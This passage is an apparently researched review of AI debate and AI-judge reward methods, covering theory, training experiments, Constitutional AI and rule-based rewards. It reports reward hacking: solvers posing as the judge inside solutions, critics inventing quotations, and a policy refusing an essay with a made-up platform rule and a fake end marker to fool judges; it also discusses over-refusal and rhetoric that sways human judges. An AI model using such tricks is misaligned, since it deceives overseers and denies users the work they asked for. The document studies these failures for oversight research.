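The prover gains reward when it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. The estimator loses the same amount.

The estimator can win without locating the error in the prover's argument. Suppose the argument has ten subclaims and one is false, but neither model can identify it. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the conclusion, which needs all ten, has a probability of zero. To earn much reward, the prover would have to find a probability that is badly wrong. But nine of the ten subclaims are true, so the prover will most likely pick one for which the estimate is off by only 10 points.

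However, a dishonest estimator could give the same reply when all ten subclaims are true. Each estimate would be off by only 10 points, but the conclusion would be off by 100. An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion holds despite small doubts about its subclaims.

The paper calls this property stability and measures it with a number, ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims to be right has ρ = 10. A conclusion that needs only a majority can be much more stable. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. An objector would have to discredit 100 of the 400 to remove the majority, which requires a 25% chance that each favorable study is wrong, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needed all 400 studies to be right, ρ would be 400.

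The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** If the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument and the argument is stable, an honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of levels of splitting.
- **Soundness:** Even if neither condition holds, an estimator using somewhat more computation than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero.

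When both conditions hold for nearly all questions, the prover answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds.

The protocol thus keeps false answers from winning by also rejecting true arguments that are unstable, so some true answers will lose. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't provide a way to do that for unstable arguments. How serious this limitation is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem doesn't establish.

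The bounds may also be unfavorable. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, which is a weak training signal. The bound on the estimator's work contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten.

The 2025 preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, so accounts based on it may give the wrong condition. The version described here is from July 2026.

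### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) of a debate that the judge must read to reach the right verdict.

They first considered a calculation by a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's name, output and two inputs, which takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. A circuit with 1,024 gates needs 13 bits, and one with about a million needs 23. This is close to the minimum, because the judge must read about 20 bits when a question has a million bits that can each affect the answer.

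Their main result extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently decide, with the number of bits growing only with the logarithm of the question's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the question's length.

Judging even a few bits can take a human a long time. A single bit might record whether a study has a serious flaw, which could take an expert hours to decide. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge that makes no mistakes, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. It does show that the number of things a judge must look at need not be the main obstacle.

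### Certifying an answer and learning to give it

All these theorems describe what good debaters can prove to a judge, but training must first produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that models may be unable to learn a winning strategy even when one exists.

In this setup, the debaters don't know how the judge will respond to different arguments. In each round, a proposer answers a question and defends its answer against a responder, and then both see the judge's verdict. They are never told the true answer, so they have to infer it from the verdicts.

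In one example, there is a single question with two possible answers, and the proposer chooses between two arguments. The first argument always leads the judge to the right answer. After the second, the judge picks whichever answer the responder supports. The proposer tries combinations of answer and argument until one wins, then keeps using it. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder then happens to support that answer, the proposer wins every round with the wrong answer.

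The standard objective does not prevent this. Each debater is trained to minimize its worst-case losses, and the responder's worst case is a proposer who is always right and has an unbeatable argument. The responder then loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies count as equally good. Counting only avoidable losses, known as regret, solves the problem in this example and reduces the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5. The failure is somewhat artificial, though, since a responder trained by trial and error would probably discover which reply wins.

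In another constructed example, opposing debaters who minimize regret can still be wrong in half of the rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperative debaters share the goal of finding the truth, and debate originally used opponents because developers couldn't assume their models had that goal.

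Their result on unreliable judges applies more directly to RLHF, because human evaluators make mistakes. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, then in some cases every learner makes mistakes in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where all but k of the labels the learner sees are correct, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. Debate can therefore magnify a small rate of judging errors, even when the debaters cooperate.

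These are worst-case results for debaters who know only a set of possible judges. Language models start with extensive knowledge of how people judge arguments, and the 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate assumes the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. The better that assumption holds, the less the debaters have to learn from verdicts. Accurate prediction doesn't help when the human judgment is wrong, because a debater that predicts the mistake can use it to win.

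## What happens when debate supplies the reward: the experiments

The theorems about debate assume capable debaters and a judge whose mistakes stay within known limits. In 2018, researchers could not check whether language models meet those conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, the models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues used toy experiments such as the one with handwritten digits. Later experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge pick the right answer, and whether training on the judge's verdicts makes a model better at the task.

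### Judges with and without the text

The early tests mostly measured the judge's accuracy and did not train the debaters. Many used QuALITY, the reading dataset from the experiment on misled evaluators. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a typical design. The debaters can read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge can't see. Each debater argues for one of two answers and can show the judge certified quotes from the story.

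The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer with no opponent. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. The talk calls consultancy a stand-in for RLHF, and in both the evaluator hears only one side.

The results depended heavily on whether the judge could see the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge and found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text and found gains with language models as debaters. Parrish and colleagues (2022) let the judge see the passage and found no significant improvement from short debates between people. Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind included mathematics, coding and logic questions that the judge could read in full, and found smaller and less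 consistent gains over consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this pattern as a sign that some of the early gains came from finding evidence. A debater who quotes the decisive paragraph helps a judge who has never seen it, even if the debate doesn't improve the judge's reasoning. That is useful, but the usual problem in RLHF is that the evaluator can see the whole output and still can't tell whether it is right.

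Elasky and colleagues also point out that consultancy can be an unfairly weak baseline because it forces a model to defend answers it would not have chosen. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

Two teams then trained the debaters on QuALITY. Radhakrishnan tried this at Anthropic in 2023, without a significant gain in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain, again with a judge who could not read the story. The researchers used a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. They assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so their experiment could show that debates became more informative, but not whether training on verdicts teaches a model to give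 right answers.

### Adding a critic to an RLAIF run

In Google DeepMind's August 2026 study, the model chose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems, which were held back from training. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

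A debate run worked like this:

1. The policy acts as the solver and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the critic and attacks the solution.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favor. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
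5. The policy trains on its rewards in both roles.

If six of the eight verdicts favor the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The RLAIF baseline left out the critic, so the judge read only the problem and the solution. A third kind of run used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the solver for matching the reference answer. The researchers treated this as an approximate upper limit. In the other runs, they used reference answers only to measure the results.

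After training, the developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the team accepts that the critic may lie as long as its attacks make the solver more accurate. The 2018 proposal had the more ambitious aim of getting both debaters to be honest.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

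MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. At first, the judge accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. Later it accepts 68 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 70% to 95%, although no more solutions are right than before. The judge's accuracy has fallen only from 80% to 71%, but its MCC has dropped to 0.15.

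Something similar happened in the baseline runs, where the reward kept rising while the MCC and the solver's accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

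With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. The solver's accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| Reference answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Before rounding, RLAIF scored 72.63%, debate 74.74% and RLVR 77.30%. Debate gained 2.11 percentage points over RLAIF, which is 45% of the 4.67-point gap between RLAIF and RLVR.

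That percentage describes a small absolute gain, measured across three baseline runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% chance that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this figure overstates the certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The stability matters more than the extra two points. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and developers would use an AI judge mainly on tasks that don't have one. With the baseline, they could easily train past the peak without noticing, because the reward would still be rising.

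The debate runs also differed from the baseline in more than the critique. To keep training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could have delayed the reward hacking, but a delay seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through the debate runs and stayed there, and head-to-head tests of earlier and later versions showed little consistent improvement after that point.

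Some simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, as people do in ordinary RLHF, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps also gave worse results.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. A critique helped more with this judge than with the standard one. Adding a rebuttal from the solver helped further, whereas preliminary tests with the standard judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal. With both a critique and a rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as it was under the standard judge with a critique alone.

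In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test because they didn't try it on a model that had learned to mislead people during earlier training.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic exploited the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the study that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whether the solution is right or wrong, the solver gets almost no reward and has little to learn from.

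The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward when a critique exceeded the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. The solver's accuracy stayed stable under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game.

The 150-word limit on the critic offsets its advantage of going second. The critic reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to write one that can withstand any attack. But the limit also restricts honest criticism, since a subtle error may take more words to explain.

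One prompt told the critic to be fair and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution, but by the end of training the critic behaved the same way under both. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

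The judge may be part of the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained the critic with the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may not change its verdict readily enough.

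Kenton and colleagues think that critics built on current models will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Their main result, that debate reduced reward hacking by the solver, held only after they found a rule that restrained the critic.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

In a similar experiment without such a tight limit, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver's accuracy rose but the judge became less reliable. The critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

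The solver could improve while the judge got worse because the judge only has to favor correct solutions on average. If it accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task. Wells and colleagues used a policy that had nearly mastered its dataset before training began, and Kenton's team thinks this is why the Wells team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The rules probably matter too. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, because the critic in Kenton's study also took over until the team shortened the critiques.

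In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover–estimator debate on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They too report an incentive problem, even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

Training a critic is therefore risky as well as expensive, so it is important to know whether an ordinary model with a suitable prompt could serve as the critic instead. Gould and colleagues (2026) at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this without updating any model's weights. Their method extends best-of-n sampling to both sides of a debate.

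For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. After reading each critique, a judge estimated the chance that the solution was correct. The researchers imitated a trained critic by giving more weight to the critiques that lowered this estimate most, and a trained solver by favoring the solutions that kept the highest estimates after criticism. They could adjust the strength of each selection separately. A version with rebuttals needed about 52,500 model calls per question and cost around $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

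Without a critic, stronger selection by the judge made the chosen solutions to coding problems more likely to win but less likely to be correct. On grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reduced exploitation of the judge on coding problems and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on code and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no measurable difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's estimates over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while favoring the harshest ones helped only on coding problems with rebuttals. The researchers' estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit, so they did not conclude that training the critic is useless.

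This conflicts with Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which fixed critics did no better than having no critic at all. Best-of-n sampling may have been too weak a test. It selects a solution for each question from outputs the model already produces, whereas training can teach the model one trick that it then uses on every question. A solver trained long enough against a fixed critic may find such a trick, and a critic that also trains could learn to expose it.

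If fixed critics turn out to be enough, debate would lose much of what distinguishes it from RRM. The evaluator would have an assistant that points out flaws, and two models would not need to compete.

An example from Arcadia Alignment also shows how a critique can succeed for the wrong reason. The problem asked for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The model's program used an incorrect formula. One critique tested it on a center with two neighbors and calculated 6 steps, which matched the program's output. The judge then gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique tested the same case, calculated 4 steps and declared the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

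The researchers present the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbor, one step back and an average of three more to reach the second. Both critiques contain an arithmetic mistake, and the judge reached the right verdict because it accepted the critique whose wrong answer happened to differ from the program's.

### When a critique improves the verdict

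Elasky and colleagues tested more directly when a critique helps a judge. They treated the judge's verdicts of right or wrong as reward labels, which a developer could later use for training, and compared them with the truth. They did not train any models on the labels.

One model solved a coding problem or grid puzzle. A second copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, so it could support an answer it thought was right. A weaker judge read the exchange. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same solver but no critic.

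The table shows the gain in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. For a sample of correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking rather than summarizing the models' output.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
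| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and had no significant effect in the last two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

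Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that both held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of accepting them on the critic's word. With only five pairings, and no case where one condition held without the other, the experiment can't show which matters more.

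To meet the first condition, a critic has to be better at checking solutions than the judge it is supposed to help. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, which is the assumption behind RRM, but that was not enough.

In the three successful pairings, the critiques seem to have helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. Fewer false approvals would be especially useful in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat the error. These rates are also a useful check on macro-F1, which could exaggerate the benefit because it penalizes a judge that approves nearly everything. If half of the answers are right, a judge that approves 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, while one that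 approves 50% at random scores 0.50.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Verdicts with and without further rebuttals agreed in 94 to 99% of cases. A developer who just wants better labels could therefore ask for only one independent critique. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this advice to training, where later turns might have other benefits.

### People as judges

All of these training experiments used tasks with checkable answers, because the researchers could not have measured the reward hacking without them. Debate is meant for tasks that lack such answers, such as judging a research plan, where a sound argument may be harder to distinguish from a merely persuasive one.

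The judges in these recent experiments were also AI models. Google DeepMind's study used one judge model, and Elasky and colleagues used one for each pairing, always from the same family as the debaters. Arcadia Alignment tried several. Judges that resemble the debaters may share their blind spots, so human judges could produce different results. Kenton and colleagues envision people designing the rules of the debate and auditing the results rather than judging outputs.

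*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent character, chosen because many readers had suspected that person. The debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. The judges did not read the story and had to rely on the debate.

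The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgment:

- **Anchoring:** giving too much weight to information that comes first.
- **Verbosity:** taking a longer argument for a better one.
- **Fallacies:** failing to notice faulty logic, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** treating technical or legal language as a sign of expertise.

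Each tactic appeared on the culprit's side in some debates and on the innocent suspect's side in others. There were two versions of each combination and one unaltered debate per story, for a total of 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people, who each judged one debate and received a bonus if they named the culprit.

The tactics shifted judgments toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the two sides would otherwise have won equally often, the manipulating side would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None of these was statistically significant, and the study can't show that one tactic works better than another.

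Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the tactic may have protected them, but people who notice manipulation may also be more careful readers.

The judges did poorly even apart from the manipulation. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, on average little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. However, the order was fixed within each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the gap may be partly due to some mysteries being harder.

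Two features of the design probably make the 8.6-point shift larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers first tested every manipulated debate on six language models and rewrote it unless at least one model moved toward the manipulating side and none moved away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the manipulated argument. A real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon.

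The study also has no consultancy condition. It shows that rhetoric can still sway people who hear both sides, but the tactics might work even better on a judge who hears only one.

Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use these tactics and did not study whether training would produce them. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, the critic learned one of the four on its own, winning by writing longer critiques. The judge in those runs was an AI, and no one has yet tested whether a critic trained on people's verdicts would learn the same tactic.

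## Rewards from AI judges, and how much of them is still human

In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, an AI model gave every verdict. A reward counts as human-derived if it traces back to human judgments, whether people made them case by case or wrote them down as principles. This definition is broad, and current training methods fit it more or less loosely.

### Five sources of reward

The table below starts with the source in which people take part most directly.

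| Source of the reward | What people supply | What scores a new output |
|---|---|---|
| A person compares outputs | Each comparison | A reward model fitted to the comparisons |
| A person compares outputs with AI help | Each comparison, made with an assistant's report | A reward model fitted to the comparisons |
| An AI judge learns from people's labels | Labels or written critiques, collected in advance | The AI judge |
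| An AI judge applies written principles | The principles or rubrics | The AI judge, or a reward model fitted to its choices |
| A program checks the answer | The problem, with an answer key or tests | The program |

The table's order does not reflect quality, since a program that checks arithmetic makes fewer mistakes than a tired person. The categories also overlap. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that even in ordinary RLHF the reward comes from a model and not directly from a person. That model is already a simple AI judge trained on people's labels. Further down the table, people write rules for a model to interpret instead of choosing between particular outputs.

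### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and they wanted to train it without any human labels for harm. They began with a model that ordinary RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. The first stage used supervised learning:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
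2. The researchers ask the model to criticize its answer according to a principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. The model replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites its answer in light of the critique, and now advises against hacking.
4. The model repeats the critique and revision with new principles, for four revisions in all.
5. A base model trains on the revised answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

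The second stage follows the RLHF loop with a different evaluator:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model receives both answers as a multiple-choice question, with a principle from another list of 16. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. The feedback model's probabilities become the label. If it gives the first answer 80%, the label is 0.8 and not a plain win.
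4. A reward model trains on these labels together with people's comparisons for helpfulness.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's score, exactly as in RLHF.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Harmful prompts for the first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Principles | Two lists of 16 | None |
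| Critiques and revisions | A few worked examples | Four of each per harmful prompt |

About 57% of the comparisons behind the reward therefore came from a model. People's comparisons still shaped everything to do with helpfulness. In one version of the method, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. This was the helpful model trained by RLHF, so people's comparisons also indirectly influenced its harm labels.

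Crowdworkers then talked to the finished models and compared their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human harm labels. But the test favored the new method. The crowdworkers who supplied the older harm labels had looked only for the less harmful reply, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one. Some of the human-feedback models' disadvantage therefore reflects the instructions behind their training labels rather than a weakness of human judgment.

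The AI labels had faults as well. Policies trained for too long became harsh toward users, or told nearly everyone who sent a harmful prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. When the feedback model reasoned in writing, it assigned its choices probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

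The critiques in the first stage were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were usually less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference. Recursive reward modeling depends much more on accurate critiques.

### What its developers claimed for it

Bai and colleagues presented the method as an extreme form of "scaling supervision", their term for using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently. They named debate and amplification as earlier proposals of this kind. They wrote that their work could be thought of as an extension of RLHF, but also that it "partially replaces" it, which is accurate for the harm labels. Their stated goal was to make human supervision more effective rather than to remove it.

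*Constitutional AI* attaches two conditions to using AI to supervise other AI. The supervising model's abilities have to keep up with those of the model it supervises, and it has to stay aligned with what people intend. The paper's method doesn't secure either condition. The paper also warns that automated supervision could obscure how decisions are made and lead developers to deploy models that people have not thoroughly tested or observed.

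The experiment also did not involve tasks beyond human judgment, since crowdworkers can tell that instructions for stealing groceries are harmful. On 438 test comparisons, the AI judges approached but did not match the accuracy of reward models trained on human labels. Constitutional AI made supervision cheaper and its aims easier to read, but it did not show that an AI judge can supervise work that people can't.

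### Rules in place of principles

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, considered this too vague for OpenAI's products. They broke the desired behavior into statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward becomes

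R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on people's comparisons for helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated good and bad responses to the same prompt and required the better response to outscore the worse one by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 2.0 and a set of bomb-making instructions 3.5, the rules have to favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points.

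People wrote the policy behind the rules and labeled 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, the team trained another model on human safety ratings of four responses to each of several thousand prompts. Researchers on the team then judged the results without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
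|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats unsafe content and excessive refusal as equally serious. The headline scores were 97.1 for the model trained with rules and 91.7 for the one trained on human ratings. This shows that the rules gave a better balance, but it does not show that they made the model safer. The model trained on human ratings produced no unsafe content in this test and lost points only for refusing too often, which is why even a model with no safety data scored higher. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time by an automated measure. The rules raised this to 96%, and human ratings raised it to nearly 100%.

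Much of the refusing came from how the team collected the human data. The first model trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the examples for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model barely learned to penalize refusing them. The researchers partly fixed this by inserting refusals by hand. Annotators also relied on assumptions the instructions didn't cover. For people considering self-harm, some preferred replies that gave a US hotline number, which is no use in other countries.

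The researchers can correct such a mistake by changing a sentence in the rules, as long as the grader applies the new rule properly. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues thought the approach would be harder to use for something like the quality of an essay. They acknowledged that it reduces human supervision and could magnify the grader's biases, and suggested combining it with human data.

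### What laboratories say about current models

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text the model trained on. Preferences can come from people, an AI judge or both, as in Constitutional AI, so this entry rules out only a reward that comes entirely from programs. The system card released with the model includes a section on crowd workers.

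OpenAI states that the data for GPT-5.5 include material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. It also states that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without identifying what assigns the reward. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment partly to changes in "grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by a person, an AI judge or a program. These statements don't give the share of the reward that comes from each source.

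Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that RLHF and RLAIF remain the main ways of training models on tasks whose results a program cannot check.

### Judges that reason, and policies that mislead them

Liu, Yu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether an AI judge gives a better reward if it reasons before it scores. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on reward hacking, they used a large model as the "gold" judge in place of people, in this case OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained small language models against each judge for up to 1,200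 steps.

The agreement figures below measure how closely the smaller judges matched the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Low |
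| 4 billion parameters, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | Very high |

A judge's agreement on fixed examples was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in training. The rubrics made the large judge the most accurate of the four, but policies still learned to exploit it.

One of the policies that succeeded in the last row, based on Llama 3.1, did so by misleading the gold judge too. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade it to write text. It then added a false marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule against essays on personal habits. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the policy's responses, and all of them used this strategy.

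The gold judge kept giving such responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the trick. The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses did even better, largely by inventing extra requirements that its own response met.

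The small judge may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so that whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. But GPT-4.1 supplied none of that reasoning, which suggests that some weaknesses are common to many AI judges. The solver in Google DeepMind's study had found a related trick, posing as the judge in its own solutions.

Anyone who asked for an essay would notice that they hadn't received one, but the fault persisted because only models judged the responses. In the experiment on misled evaluators described earlier, people approved wrong answers because the errors were hard to find. The result has limits, since the policies were small and the two policies based on other models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

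### Bringing human critiques back

Some researchers are trying to put more human judgment into the AI judge. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding it when its choice matches a recorded preference. But with only two options, the model can choose correctly for bad reasons, which training then reinforces.

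Li and colleagues had 60,000 pairs of responses, of which 12,000 came with critiques written by people. A large language model turned each human critique into a list of key points. A second model learned to write such lists for pairs that had no human critique. A third checked the reward model's critique against the list and counted the points that were right (m), missing (u) or wrong (e):

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

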